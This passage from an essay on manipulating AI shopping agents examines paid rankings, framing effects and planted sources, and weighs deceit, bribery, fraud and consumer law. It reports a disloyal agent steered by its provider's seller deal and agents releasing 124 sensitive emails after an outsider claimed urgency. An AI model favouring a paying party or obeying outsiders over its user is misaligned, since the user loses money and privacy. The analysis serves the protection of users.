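
Parmer doubts that these tactics are as innocent as she assumes. Even if they are, he argues, manipulation could still be wrong by default. The conventions of competitive activities produce goods the participants share, such as enjoyment, and this could explain why a normally wrong tactic is acceptable there. He makes a related point about Gibert's case of a negotiator who manipulates a hostage taker. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for manipulating him, just as nobody owes him one for locking him up, even though locking people up is normally wrong.

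Shopping resembles a contest in some respects. Everyone knows that a seller wants to sell and will describe its headphones favourably, so the seller in Frame has a reasonable defence. The marketplace has a weaker one, because it presents itself as the place where sellers compete, not as a competitor. In Prior, the articles may look like the work of independent reviewers who aren't taking part. The defence also depends on the participants knowing what moves to expect. Basketball players know about taunting, but few conventions have been settled yet for dealing with someone else's shopping agent.

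### "Something has to come first"

The marketplace's last defence is that every list has an order and every order may influence agents. In Noggle's example, a man on a crowded subway car uses the crush to knock a rival out of the door. He could also say that some bumping was unavoidable, but that wouldn't excuse the push. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Douglas and Renzo have made similar arguments. The marketplace has to put some pair of headphones first, but it doesn't have to choose the pair by payment. It could shuffle the list or rank the headphones by how well they suit the request.

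Shuffling might not get Ana better headphones on average, because her agent would still favor whichever pair came first. But the comparison with the subway shows that the marketplace can't defend selling a slot by pointing out that a random order would have had a similar effect.

The comparison also has a limit that helps Gibert. It is obvious what the man on the subway did wrong, because everyone has a right not to be shoved off a train, but people have no equally obvious right concerning the order of a list their software reads. The example shows that the marketplace's excuse fails, but a separate argument is needed to show that the marketplace wronged Ana. That argument is strongest where the marketplace led her to expect an honest ranking, and weaker where it relies on the idea that her agent's reasoning is partly hers.

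### Who answers, and who pays

If someone did wrong Ana, several parties may share the responsibility. Garcia-Godinez distinguishes having to answer for an action from having to compensate for the damage. A principal and a proxy normally both have to answer for their joint action, since each contributed intentionally, but either may have an excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't their fault. Who owes compensation depends on the proxy's authority. If a spokesperson follows her instructions in making an announcement that causes damage, the company must compensate the people harmed. If she ignored her instructions, she must compensate the company, though the company may also be liable for supervising her badly.

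These rules divide responsibility between a principal and a proxy. In Ana's case, an outsider influenced her agent, and the rules don't settle what he owes her. The agent also can't take a proxy's share of the responsibility, because it can't justify itself to her or compensate her. Someone else has to take that share, and the obvious candidate is the provider, which designed the agent and offered it for this job.

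Renzo's Pre-emption Principle is a more useful rule for the outsider's share. Under it, someone who culpably or recklessly manipulates another person by intentionally giving her misleading reasons should bear the costs of her acting on them, as far as he can. For example, someone who manipulates a person into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy owes her the extra cost. Likewise, a seller whose wording made Ana's agent overpay by $17 would owe Ana $17.

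The rule also limits what a manipulator owes. In another version of the bomb case, Bianca can stop Clint either by shooting him or by throwing a grenade that will also severely injure Dan, a bystander. If she throws the grenade, she is responsible for the harm to Dan, because Al's false evidence gave her no reason to injure him. Suppose a seller's wording makes Ana's agent overpay by $17, and the agent also adds a $20 warranty that nobody promoted. The seller owes her only the $17. Ana should take her complaint about the warranty to the provider, unless she had told the agent to accept such offers.

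Renzo's rule requires an intention to mislead, so it doesn't cover the headphone maker whose software identified a serial number as a way to increase sales. But part of his reasoning still applies. He thinks manipulators should pay because they are morally responsible for the interference that caused the failure, and a company can be responsible for the effects of methods it never bothered to understand. It would be fair to ask such a company to cover at least part of the loss.

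The shares of responsibility will differ from case to case. In Order, the marketplace is the third party and bears most of the responsibility, while the seller that bought the slot bears some. In Frame, the marketplace only displays the seller's sentence, so it bears little responsibility unless its own data show that the wording sways agents and it does nothing. In Prior, the seller that paid for the articles bears more responsibility than a publisher that didn't know about the campaign. The provider's share grows as the weakness becomes better known. Selling an agent that favors the top row was excusable before anyone had measured this tendency, but it is less so now.

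Ana may be careless too, for instance if she lets her agent buy without a price limit. That could reduce what others owe her, but it doesn't change whether they wronged her, just as a burglar still wrongs someone who forgot to lock the door.

### A provider in a seller's pay

So far, the provider's worst fault has been building an agent that others can sway, but a provider may also take money to favour a seller. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the agentic loyalty problem. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. She may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

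Riedl and Desai distinguish a disloyal agent from one that exceeds its user's wishes, such as a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. Disloyalty also differs from outside influence, as when a seller words its return rate cleverly to win over an agent that is still working for Ana. A disloyal agent may weigh the evidence perfectly and then serve someone else, so making it harder to fool wouldn't help.

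This is a betrayal, and the case that it wrongs Ana is much stronger than in Order. She doesn't have to show that her agent's reasoning is part of her own agency, because the provider offered to act for her and then acted against her. Greenspan's explanation fits this case exactly, and so does the right against tampering with one's representative, which the seller infringes by paying. It would still be a betrayal if both offers cost $425 and Ana lost nothing.

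Garcia-Godinez describes a similar case, in which a chief executive negotiates a contract and takes kickbacks from the supplier. The company can argue that she exceeded her authority and that it isn't liable for what she did. Ana could argue much the same, since she never authorised a search for the provider's best commission. Whether she could then undo the purchase is a legal question. If the provider told her plainly in advance that it earns more from some sellers, it would be closer to a shop assistant than to a representative, and Ana could decide whether she wants that.

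### When nobody stands behind the judgement

Renzo's rule works only if someone can find the manipulator. If Clint can't protect himself by directing his defence at Al, Renzo accepts that Bianca may have to bear the harm after all. Likewise, if nobody can trace the influence on Ana's agent, the loss stays with her or her provider.

Walton (2026), in *The Captured Oracle*, treats this lack of anyone answerable as the central wrong. He writes about the business of shaping what AI systems tell people, and begins with a voter who asks a chatbot what a ballot measure would do. An interested party has planted one of the sources behind the answer, but she reads it as the system's own impartial judgement. Walton thinks this wrongs her even if the answer is accurate. He compares it to forging a signature on a document whose contents are true, since the forger fakes the assurance that someone vouches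 for them.

He grants that people often rely on judgements without seeing who made them. A driver obeys a speed limit without knowing who set it. But a traffic engineer did set it and can be asked why, whereas nobody takes responsibility for the chatbot's verdict.

In Walton's view, when an agent acts on such a judgement, the hidden author must answer for shaping it. The agent can't answer for acting on it, so whoever decided to let the agent act must answer for that decision. This is often the user, so Ana would have to answer for putting the agent to work, but not for the judgement a stranger planted. Walton regards the agent as the route by which the wrong reaches her, not as its victim. Safeguards that catch more planted material would make the wrong less frequent but would not change who has to answer for it.

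Walton also requires more than disclosure. He permits outsiders to influence a system if what they lead it to say is true, they disclose their interest, and a named party stands behind the judgement and accepts responsibility for it. The data sheet can easily meet these conditions, but an unlabelled paid slot can't, even in Tie. His view is therefore stricter than any of the five arguments above.

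Walton discloses that he founded Surmado, which sells services in this market, and says readers should weigh his argument accordingly. His company is on the side the paper favours, that of open and accountable influence. This is a reason to look closely at where he draws the line, though it doesn't refute him.

His weakest claim is that the wrong survives disclosure. The comparison with a forged signature works because the forger deceives people about who vouches for the document. If Ana's agent told her, "Sellers paid to influence this ranking, and nobody vouches for it," she would have no false assurance, and the ranking would no longer seem comparable to a forgery. An accurate but anonymous review doesn't seem to wrong its readers, probably because they can see it is anonymous.

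Walton could still claim that Ana deserves someone to complain to, whether or not anyone deceived her. That is reasonable, but it is more a demand on those who run markets and agents than an explanation of what was wrong with the influence. A provider could partly meet this demand by recording which pages its agent read and who paid for their placement, so that Ana at least knows whom to ask.

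## How the law treats misleading someone's representative

People had others buy, sell and negotiate for them long before software could do it. When a seller lies to a merchant's purchasing agent or bribes him, the merchant bears the loss even though he never dealt with the seller directly. In common-law countries, where judges have built much of the law case by case, the merchant can sue over the lie or the bribe, but under different conditions.

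### Lies told to a representative

A person can sue for deceit if someone makes a false statement to get them to act on it, knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is true, and they lose by acting on it. A company can also sue for deceit, although others can mislead it only through the people who act for it. In a case before the High Court of Australia (1934), one company's negotiator had told another company's chairman that a required number of shares had been allotted, and later handed him a prospectus containing the same statement. But investors had subscribed in cash for only 86,000 shares. The claim for deceit belonged to the chairman's company rather than to him.

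The same court's decision in *Commercial Banking Co of Sydney v R H Brown & Co* (1972) is a leading authority on lies that reach someone through a go-between. Some wool growers worried that a buyer might not pay, so they asked their bank to inquire about the buyer. The buyer's bank sent back a favourable report that its manager knew to be false. When the growers lost their money and sued, the buyer's bank argued that it had written only to another bank. The judges held it liable because the manager must have known that the growers' bank was asking on behalf of a customer.

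A lie to a representative can count as a lie to the principal if the liar expects it to guide what the principal does. A representative's acts within his authority also count as the principal's, so if he relies on the lie while acting for her, she has relied on it too. If Ana sent a human shopper and he relied on an invented battery test that the seller showed him, she would have a claim even if she never saw the test.

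This is of limited help to Ana because none of the six cases contains a false statement. However, judges can find a falsehood in a half-truth, and a list headed "best match" arguably implies that nobody paid for first place, so some versions of Order could count as deceit. Deceit is much harder to establish in Frame, since the seller reports its return rate correctly.

### Secret payments

The leading English authority on secret payments is the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025). In civil law, a bribe is a payment to someone whom the payer knows to be acting for the other side, made without the other side's knowledge and consent. The principal doesn't have to show that anyone lied to her or acted dishonestly. Three rules, which Lord Justice Romer set out in 1900, make her claim easier still:

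1. The court won't ask why the payer paid.
2. It presumes that the payment influenced the agent, and nobody may offer evidence to the contrary.
3. If the agent was buying for her, it assumes that the payment inflated the price by at least its own amount.

One of the judges who developed the second rule justified it in 1899 by saying it would be "almost impossible to ascertain" what effect a bribe had had. Another had warned in 1878 against letting an agent who had agreed to such a payment argue that it hadn't made him disloyal. The Supreme Court added that strict rules deter bribery, and that deterrence is needed as much now as it was then.

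The first of these reasons is weaker for Ana's agent. Nobody can rerun a human buyer's decision without the bribe, but researchers can show an agent the same page hundreds of times with one thing changed, so the effect of a payment is sometimes easier to measure on software than on a person. Deterrence is still a good reason for strictness, because few principals will run such an experiment.

The rules would matter most if a seller paid the company behind Ana's agent. In an example from Riedl and Desai, such a deal made the user pay $25 too much. If the seller had paid $10 for that deal and the payment was a bribe, the user could recover the $10 without proving any loss, or the $25 if she proved she lost it, but not both.

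Proving that a payment was a bribe is difficult because the recipient must be a fiduciary, meaning someone who has undertaken to act for the principal with single-minded loyalty. The customers in *Hopcraft* (UK Supreme Court, 2025) failed on this point. They had bought cars on credit through dealers who took commissions from the lenders, with little or no disclosure. The court held that the dealers had never agreed to set aside their own interest in selling cars. According to the court's press summary, an offer to find the best deal is not an offer to act altruistically.

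One customer, Mr Johnson, won on a different ground, under a statute on unfair credit relationships. His dealer's commission was 55% of the total he was charged for credit, and the paperwork gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing freely from a panel of lenders.

A marketplace that sells its top slot looks a lot like the car dealer, since everyone knows it wants to make money from sales, so paying for that slot is probably not bribery. A provider that tells Ana its agent works only for her is closer to being a fiduciary. If it is one, a vague notice that it "may receive commissions" won't protect the seller who pays it. The seller is protected only if all the material facts are disclosed to Ana and she then gives informed consent.

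Goukamp (2026), in *The tort of bribery*, suggests that the court's account of the rule's history may surprise specialists, because none of the great twentieth-century English works on civil wrongs mentions bribery as a separate wrong. The rule binds English courts regardless of its origins.

### A machine has no mind to deceive

Both bodies of law assumed that the representative was human. When machines began to take money and open barriers, lawyers had to decide whether a person could deceive a machine. The traditional answer, which they linked to *Davies v Flackett* (1973), was no, because a machine has no mind. In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison and Another* (2004), a man facing extradition to Germany for misusing other people's passwords relied on this answer. The judges said that the 1973 case was no authority for it, and that in any case he had deceived people as well as a machine.

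Parliament then removed most of the doubt for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or expose someone else to a loss. Section 2(5) extends this to representations submitted to "any system or device" built to handle communications, even if no human is involved. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. They justify the rule by saying it would be artificial to treat a false statement differently because only software received it.

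These words easily cover a shopping agent. A seller who dishonestly gives it an invented test result commits fraud even if the agent ignores the result, because the offence doesn't require anyone to believe the statement or lose money. The Act also counts a statement as false if it is misleading and the person making it knows that it might be. A prosecutor could try to apply this definition to Frame, but would have to show that a correct return rate was misleading and that the seller chose its words dishonestly.

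German legislators instead kept the old idea that only people can be deceived and created a separate offence, computer fraud. Heinrich (2024), in *Computerbetrug, § 263a StGB*, explains that the offence has every element of ordinary fraud except deception and error, since only humans can err. In their place, the offender must influence the result of a data-processing operation.

Germany's computer fraud offence is broadly worded, so for one common form of it, the unauthorised use of data, judges ask whether the same conduct would have been fraud if directed at a person. According to a case note from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU, 2026), withdrawing money with someone else's card is computer fraud only if the same conduct at a bank counter would have been ordinary fraud. It isn't enough that the card's owner would have objected, and the offender needn't have defeated a technical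 safeguard.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025) applied this test to a man who had robbed someone of a bank card and used it to buy cigarettes from a machine by contactless payment, without entering a PIN. The judges concluded that an imagined bank clerk would not have taken the tap of the card to mean that the man was entitled to use it. The bank had chosen to skip the identity check for such payments and verified only that the card wasn't blocked and was within its limit. The court overturned the conviction for computer fraud but not the one for robbery.

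The imaginary clerk also helps with Ana's case. We can ask whether the seller's conduct would have deceived a human shopper in her agent's place. An invented battery test would have, and so might a paid slot at the top of a list headed "best match". But this comparison misses influences that work only on machines. For example, a seller might buy the second slot of the top row only because one model happens to favour it, and that would not deceive a human shopper.

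Austrian law also reserves ordinary fraud for the deception of a natural person. According to a summary of Supreme Court decisions on JUSLINE, a legal database, someone who manipulates a device commits ordinary fraud only if a person is deceived into making the damaging decision. If the loss follows directly from the automated process, it is a different offence, even if a person was watching. Under that rule, using a false claim to get Ana to approve a cart would be ordinary fraud, while manipulating an agent that buys on its own would be the other offence, even if Ana was supervising it.

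### Consumer protection and the word "consumer"

Fraud law mostly covers falsehoods. Rules against unfair selling cover more conduct, and some explicitly prohibit manipulation, but they were written with human shoppers in mind.

| Rule | Words that fix who must be affected | Does influence on Ana's agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "the behaviour of a person or a group of persons" | No, unless it also distorts what Ana does |
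| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 5 | "the average consumer whom it reaches or to whom it is addressed" | Arguably, if the agent's decision counts as hers |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | "the recipients of their service" | Arguably, if she uses the platform through her agent |
| US FTC Act, section 5 | "substantial injury to consumers" | Yes for unfair practices, less clearly for deceptive ones |

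The AI Act helps the least, although it looks the most promising. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In Order and Frame, the distorted decision is the agent's rather than a person's. Even if the agent repeated the seller's wording to Ana and she bought the headphones because of it, paying an extra $17 would hardly be significant harm.

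The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines a consumer as a natural person, which includes Ana but not her agent. A court could hold that a listing reaches Ana when it reaches the software she sent, but it would then have to decide whose weaknesses matter. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, although the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that biases can impair such a person's decisions. There is no obvious equivalent for agents. The return-rate wording was worth 22.3% of the price to GPT-4o and nothing to Llama-3.3-70B, so it is hard to say how an average agent would respond.

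One part of the directive avoids this problem. Since 2019, its list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances has included giving search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. Nobody has to prove that the payment changed a decision. The ban covers responses to "a consumer's online search query", so it would apply to Order, and also to Tie, where Ana loses nothing, if a search her agent runs for her counts as her own. That seems the natural reading.

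Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't cover practices to which the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already applies, which excludes much of what a marketplace might do to a shopper. If a court decided that the directive didn't protect someone who shops through an agent, Article 25 might become more important, but judges would face the same doubt about whether the person or the agent made the decision.

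American law fits better because one half of section 5 concerns injury rather than anyone's state of mind. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Ana can't easily avoid an influence she never sees. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so an overcharge of $1.30 on each of millions of purchases could qualify. The other half of section 5 covers deception, which means practices likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. To use it, the Commission would have to argue that misleading Ana's agent misleads Ana.

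The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may settle some of this. It is meant to address manipulative design, among other things. The European Commission consulted the public on it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on it before it became law.

The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules, included guiding principles in its 2023 interim report on automated decision-making. They attribute a digital assistant's actions to the consumer and call for protecting the assistant itself from manipulation. These principles are not law either, but they avoid the strained reading that a listing "reaches" a consumer who never sees it.

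### Can agency law carry over?

Many writers have tried to apply agency law to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt thinks agency law is better at identifying the problems than at solving them. It explains why a principal should worry about what her agent knows that she doesn't, how much discretion it has, and whom it serves. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

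Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are even more sceptical about applying the doctrine directly, because human agents behave well partly to avoid losing money or going to prison, and software can't suffer either. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they propose using agency law to identify harms that engineers would then prevent by technical means. For example, developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and could also train them to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest.

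Agency law expects an agent to answer to the person it acts for, but the company that built Ana's agent keeps influencing what it does, extensively and mostly out of her sight. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls such companies shadow principals and argues that agency law currently has no adequate way to deal with them. She proposes adapting the doctrine rather than abandoning it.

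In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues compare how outsiders win over human and AI agents. An outsider appeals to a human agent's self-interest with a bribe or the promise of future business. An AI agent has no self-interest to appeal to, but it can't verify who its legitimate user is, and everything it reads feeds into the same reasoning. In one incident they cite, agents handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. A rule about secret payments would not cover that incident, because it involved no payment.

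At the other extreme, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should mostly leave the law as it is, because "fraud is still fraud" whatever the technology. Dickinson adds that rules written for one technology tend to go out of date and to favour the large companies that help shape them.

Much of this dispute is about whether an AI agent can owe duties to its principal. A claim against an outsider often doesn't depend on that, so Dickinson's confidence is reasonable here. The wool growers could sue the buyer's bank without showing that their own bank had been disloyal or careless. Similarly, if a seller lies to Ana's agent, Ana needs only a rule that the agent's purchases count as hers. It would be odd for a court to hold her to those purchases while denying her a remedy for the lie that led to them.

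It is less reasonable for secret payments, because there the law requires someone to owe Ana loyalty. The provider is the only plausible candidate, and Lee's argument shows why it is an awkward one, since the provider may have its own commercial interests in what the agent picks. Dickinson's approach also offers little in Frame. Courts have rarely had to consider a true sentence that a seller chose because it exploits a quirk in someone's representative, since human buyers rarely have quirks that a stranger can identify quickly.

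### From legal rules to moral ones

The law on lies gives some support to the view that Ana has a complaint of her own. In the tort of deceit, the claim belongs to the principal, even if she never heard the lie. The Fraud Act shows that Parliament saw no important difference between lying to a clerk and lying to a program, but the offence is complete before anyone loses anything, so a conviction doesn't establish whom the liar wronged.

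When someone bribes an agent, judges award the principal the amount of the bribe without proof of loss, mainly because loss is hard to prove and bribery is worth deterring. Those reasons don't show that harmless influence wrongs people, since the law can penalize someone who has wronged no one, just as a driver can owe a parking fine when the car was in nobody's way. One reason judges give does bear on the moral question. In a 1988 case that the UK Supreme Court quotes, Mr Justice Millett said that the principal had been deprived of her agent's disinterested advice. She can lose such advice even when the agent chooses well, but only if someone owed it to her.

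Gaps in the law are weak evidence that an influence is innocent. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act leaves out small losses, but legislators can have good practical reasons for that without thinking that nobody is to blame for them. These statutes say "person" mostly because people, not AI agents, did the shopping when legislators wrote them.

Law can also change what is wrong. If marketplaces must label paid rankings, Ana may reasonably assume that an unlabelled list contains none, and a marketplace that omits the label then lets her down in a way it wouldn't have without the rule. Greenspan holds that manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, and on that view the labelling rule has become one of the terms.

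## Where information ends and manipulation begins

Fraud law is mostly about whether a seller told the truth, and the rules on paid rankings are mostly about whether anyone disclosed the payment. Truthfulness and disclosure are also natural tests for whether someone is informing Ana's agent or manipulating it. Two others are Ana's own endorsement and invariance, the principle that a choice shouldn't change when only the order or wording of the options does. Each test gets some cases wrong, but a better one can use parts of all four.

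### Truthfulness, disclosure and endorsement

Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness to separate information from manipulation. Their price audit could help sellers as easily as regulators, and they accept both uses as long as nobody makes false claims. But in that audit, rewording a description without changing its facts could add about $7 to the value GPT-4o placed on a $130 pair. A truthfulness test would also count honest mistakes as manipulation. A seller who accidentally prints a battery life of 48 hours instead of 40 has misinformed the agent without manipulating it.

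Under the disclosure line, an influence is legitimate if it would still work after Ana was told about it. The accurate battery test usually passes, because she would be glad that her agent had read it. But an influence can also keep working because she can't stop it. A paid slot could still sway her agent after she told it to ignore position, so the slot would count as legitimate. Honest information can also fail. If Ana dislikes the company behind the battery test, she might tell her agent to disregard the test, however accurate and relevant it is.

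Perhaps, then, an influence is legitimate if Ana endorses it. But asking her after the purchase is unreliable, because the influence may have shaped her answer. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on why manipulation is hard to define for AI systems, points out that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy about the brainwashing. In a milder case, Ana may grow fond of headphones she bought because of a paid slot. Asking her in advance avoids this problem, but then she has to judge methods she has never heard of.

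### Invariance

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) treat invariance as essential to rational choice. A person who would recognise on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem should make the same choice under both.

People often choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In one study, people compared surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Everyone received the same statistics, but some read them in terms of survival and others in terms of death. For example, one version said that 90 of every 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, and the other said that 10 die. Radiation kills nobody during treatment but has a lower five-year survival rate. The share who preferred it rose from 18% in the survival version to 44% in the mortality version. The wording affected experienced physicians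 as much as patients.

Such inconsistency can cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The opposite combination is $10 better whether they win or lose, and everyone chose it when the researchers added up the outcomes.

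Invariance works well for Order and Frame, because shuffling a list doesn't change the headphones on it, and a 10% return rate is the same fact as a 90% keep rate. But a violation shows only that two choices conflict, not which is mistaken. If Ana's agent picks one pair when it comes first and another when the order is reversed, one of those may well be the right pair for her. Invariance also doesn't apply to Prior, because the seller there adds facts instead of rewording them.

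### The ideal agent

A better test compares Ana's agent with an ideal agent, an imagined one that responds only to evidence bearing on her mandate. Give both agents the same page and the same mandate. The influence is informative so far as the ideal agent would change its choice in the same way, and any further shift comes from presentation:

presentation effect = change in the real agent's choice − change in the ideal agent's choice

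The change can be measured by how often the agent picks a pair or how much extra it would pay for it. The result can also be negative. For example, if a seller mentions a poor battery only in the last line of a long description, the agent may react less than the ideal agent would.

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar division into a mathematical model of persuasion. Framing is a message that the sender chooses before learning the facts of the case, and it may shift the receiver's starting beliefs for no good reason. A signal depends on the facts, and the receiver uses it to update those beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. In the paper's example, a clothing brand's slogan is framing because it is the same for every product in the line. A discount on one jacket is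 a signal because shoppers can learn from past prices how discounts relate to quality.

The price audit measures the change in the real agent's choice, which is the first term of the formula. For the return rates, the second term is zero because both sentences report the same fact, which gives an ideal agent no reason to prefer either pair. GPT-4o still chose the pair with the favourable wording 72% of the time at equal prices. The whole effect, a price-equivalent of 22.3%, therefore comes from presentation.

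A true sales figure is harder to assess because it is partly evidence. A pair that 10,000 people bought is perhaps less likely to disappoint. Suppose one pair in five at this price would disappoint Ana, and a disappointing pair costs her $80 in money and trouble. If the sales figure lowers that risk from 20% to 15%, it is worth 5% of $80, or $4, to her. GPT-4o treated it as worth about $17, so about $13 of that comes from presentation. To justify the full $17, the sales figure would have to remove practically all risk of disappointment. That isn't plausible, especially as the two products in the audit had the same rating from the same number of customers.

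The audit contains another hint that GPT-4o wasn't simply weighing evidence. "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth 1.3%, and the best-seller line with over 10,000 customers was worth about ten times as much. An ideal agent might give more weight to larger numbers, but such a jump would need some explanation. The second line also adds the word "best-selling", though, so the larger number may not explain the whole difference. *Framing Matters* (2026) criticizes research on language models for often changing the wording and the facts at the same time.

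More information doesn't reliably stop an AI model from being swayed by how its options are worded. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) had each model choose between a safe option and a gamble after opening up to four of seven information cards. One version described the options as gains and the other as losses. With cards, the gap between the models' choices in the two versions shrank in most models, but it met the paper's definition of small (up to 10 percentage points) in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The wording still swayed the model in 10 combinations, and the result was unclear in 6. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to such wording, so the effect may be much weaker in some agents.

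### When wording carries information

Some psychologists would dispute that the wording of a return rate is mere presentation. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. Their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team. People are more likely to mention a team's success rate if they think the team is generally impressive, so a listener who hears about its successes can reasonably think better of it. *Speakers' choice of frame based on reference point* reports that speakers also tend to call a glass half full if someone has been filling it and half empty if someone has been draining it.

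Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe framing as an unavoidable part of communication, and its effects as a sensible response to messages that carry different information. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,593 people with sentences like "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which affirms equality but also treats boys as the standard. People who were better at detecting what a speaker's word order implied were more likely to conclude that the group in the boys' position had more natural ability. This result supports the 2024 account because it is hard to explain if framing effects are just lapses in reasoning.

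All this is compatible with the ideal-agent test, because an ideal agent would use whatever a choice of words reveals. How much it reveals depends on who is speaking. Suppose Ana's friends say "nine in ten buyers keep it" about 80% of the good headphones they know and 40% of the bad ones. Hearing the phrase from them then doubles the odds that a pair is good. Sellers have a reason to say it about every pair. If they say it about 95% of good pairs and 90% of bad ones, it raises the odds by only about 6%. Dütting and colleagues note that framing which depends on the facts works the same way as a signal. A seller's framing hardly depends on the facts, so an agent that reads it as if a friend had written it is making a mistake.

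In the audit, the rival's wording is more puzzling, since few sellers would volunteer that one buyer in ten returns their product. An ideal agent might read this as candour or as a sign of trouble. The presentation effect may therefore be a little more or less than 22.3%, but leakage can't plausibly account for most of it. Leakage also doesn't explain every effect of wording on language models. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) reports that wording biased models' answers in simple numerical comparisons, where the correct answer was "more", "less" or "equal" and didn't depend on anything a speaker might imply.

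Rank can also carry information, so the objection does expose a flaw in the formula. Many shops put suitable products first, so an ideal agent that knew nothing about a particular list would give some weight to first place. An unlabelled paid slot would therefore mislead even the ideal agent, and the formula would count part of the slot's effect as information. The better a marketplace disguised its advertising, the less of the effect would count as manipulation. An invented battery test creates the same problem, because an ideal agent with no reason to suspect it would believe it.

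The remedy is to assume an informed ideal agent, one that also knows how the third party produced, chose and arranged its material, including who paid. This agent ignores the invented test and gives no weight to a slot it knows is for sale, unless makers of good headphones tend to outbid the others. This keeps what was right about the disclosure line, but it no longer matters whether Ana could use the information.

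### Lists that have to start somewhere

If a marketplace shuffled its list, every seller would benefit from first place equally often, but this would do little for Ana. Buecheler and colleagues warn that an agent that always takes the first option will pick each of two shuffled products half the time, and so appear indifferent between them. With eight shuffled products, it would find the best one an eighth of the time, by luck. Shuffling also discards useful information if the shop would otherwise have ranked products by suitability.

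It makes more sense for Ana's agent to do the shuffling. It could read the options in several different orders and keep only the preferences that stay the same. For wording, it could use what Tversky and Kahneman call a canonical representation, converting every description to one standard form before comparing them. Both return rates would become "10% returned". People don't do this spontaneously when making decisions, though they do something similar when they see a white plate as white in dim light.

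The agent should standardise the page before it weighs the options. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which studies how to train agents to protect their principals, reports that once a manipulated item enters an agent's reasoning, the agent nearly always reaches the judgement the manipulator wanted. One such item was a warning that only three allocations of an investment remained that quarter.

### A mandate with gaps

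An ideal agent is only as well defined as its mandate, and Ana's mandate leaves a lot open. Buecheler and colleagues don't treat their price-equivalents as what a cue is worth to a buyer, partly because that would require a particular user with a budget and known preferences. The $4 estimate for the sales figure would change with Ana's tastes.

Idealising the agent avoids most of the vagueness that can come from idealising a person. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers a similar test for people, which compares someone's conclusions with those of an idealised copy who has unlimited time to reflect. It casts doubt on whether such reflection has a well-defined result, since the person might go mad first. The ideal-agent test leaves Ana and her tastes as they are and improves only the agent's weighing of evidence.

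The gaps in her request still matter, so it is safest to run the test on every reasonable reading of it. If the sales figure is worth between nothing and $6 to her, depending on how she feels about returning things, then at least $11 of the $17 is due to presentation. The wording of a return rate is worth almost nothing on any reading, so a vague request doesn't excuse the seller in Frame. But like the harm account, the test can't settle whether a true sentence is manipulative when it moves the agent from a product with better sound to one with a better battery at the same price. This favours sellers when principals say little, which is a drawback of short requests.

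### From a presentation effect to manipulation

A presentation effect alone isn't manipulation, because the formula doesn't cover who caused the effect or why. A randomly shuffled list produces presentation effects, and so does an innocent sentence that one model happens to overrate. Adding carelessness, which Klenk and Baron look for, doesn't quite work, because it would also count some honest data sheets as manipulation. Planning the effect isn't enough to make it manipulation either. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* observes that anyone who explains something unfamiliar has to care what the listener ends up believing, and work towards it.

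The informed ideal agent suggests a more exact condition. A third party manipulates Ana's agent if its method produces a presentation effect and the third party relies on that effect. It relies on the effect if it would not have used the same method had every buyer, human or software, responded as an informed ideal agent would.

A company that publishes an accurate battery test only to sell headphones passes, since the test would help it sell good headphones to ideal agents too. It isn't manipulating Ana's agent, even if the agent is too impressed by exact figures. The software that settled on mentioning a printed serial number fails, because that sentence would not have increased sales to ideal agents. The researchers who moved products around a mock shop also pass, because they would have run the same experiment on ideal agents and found no effect.

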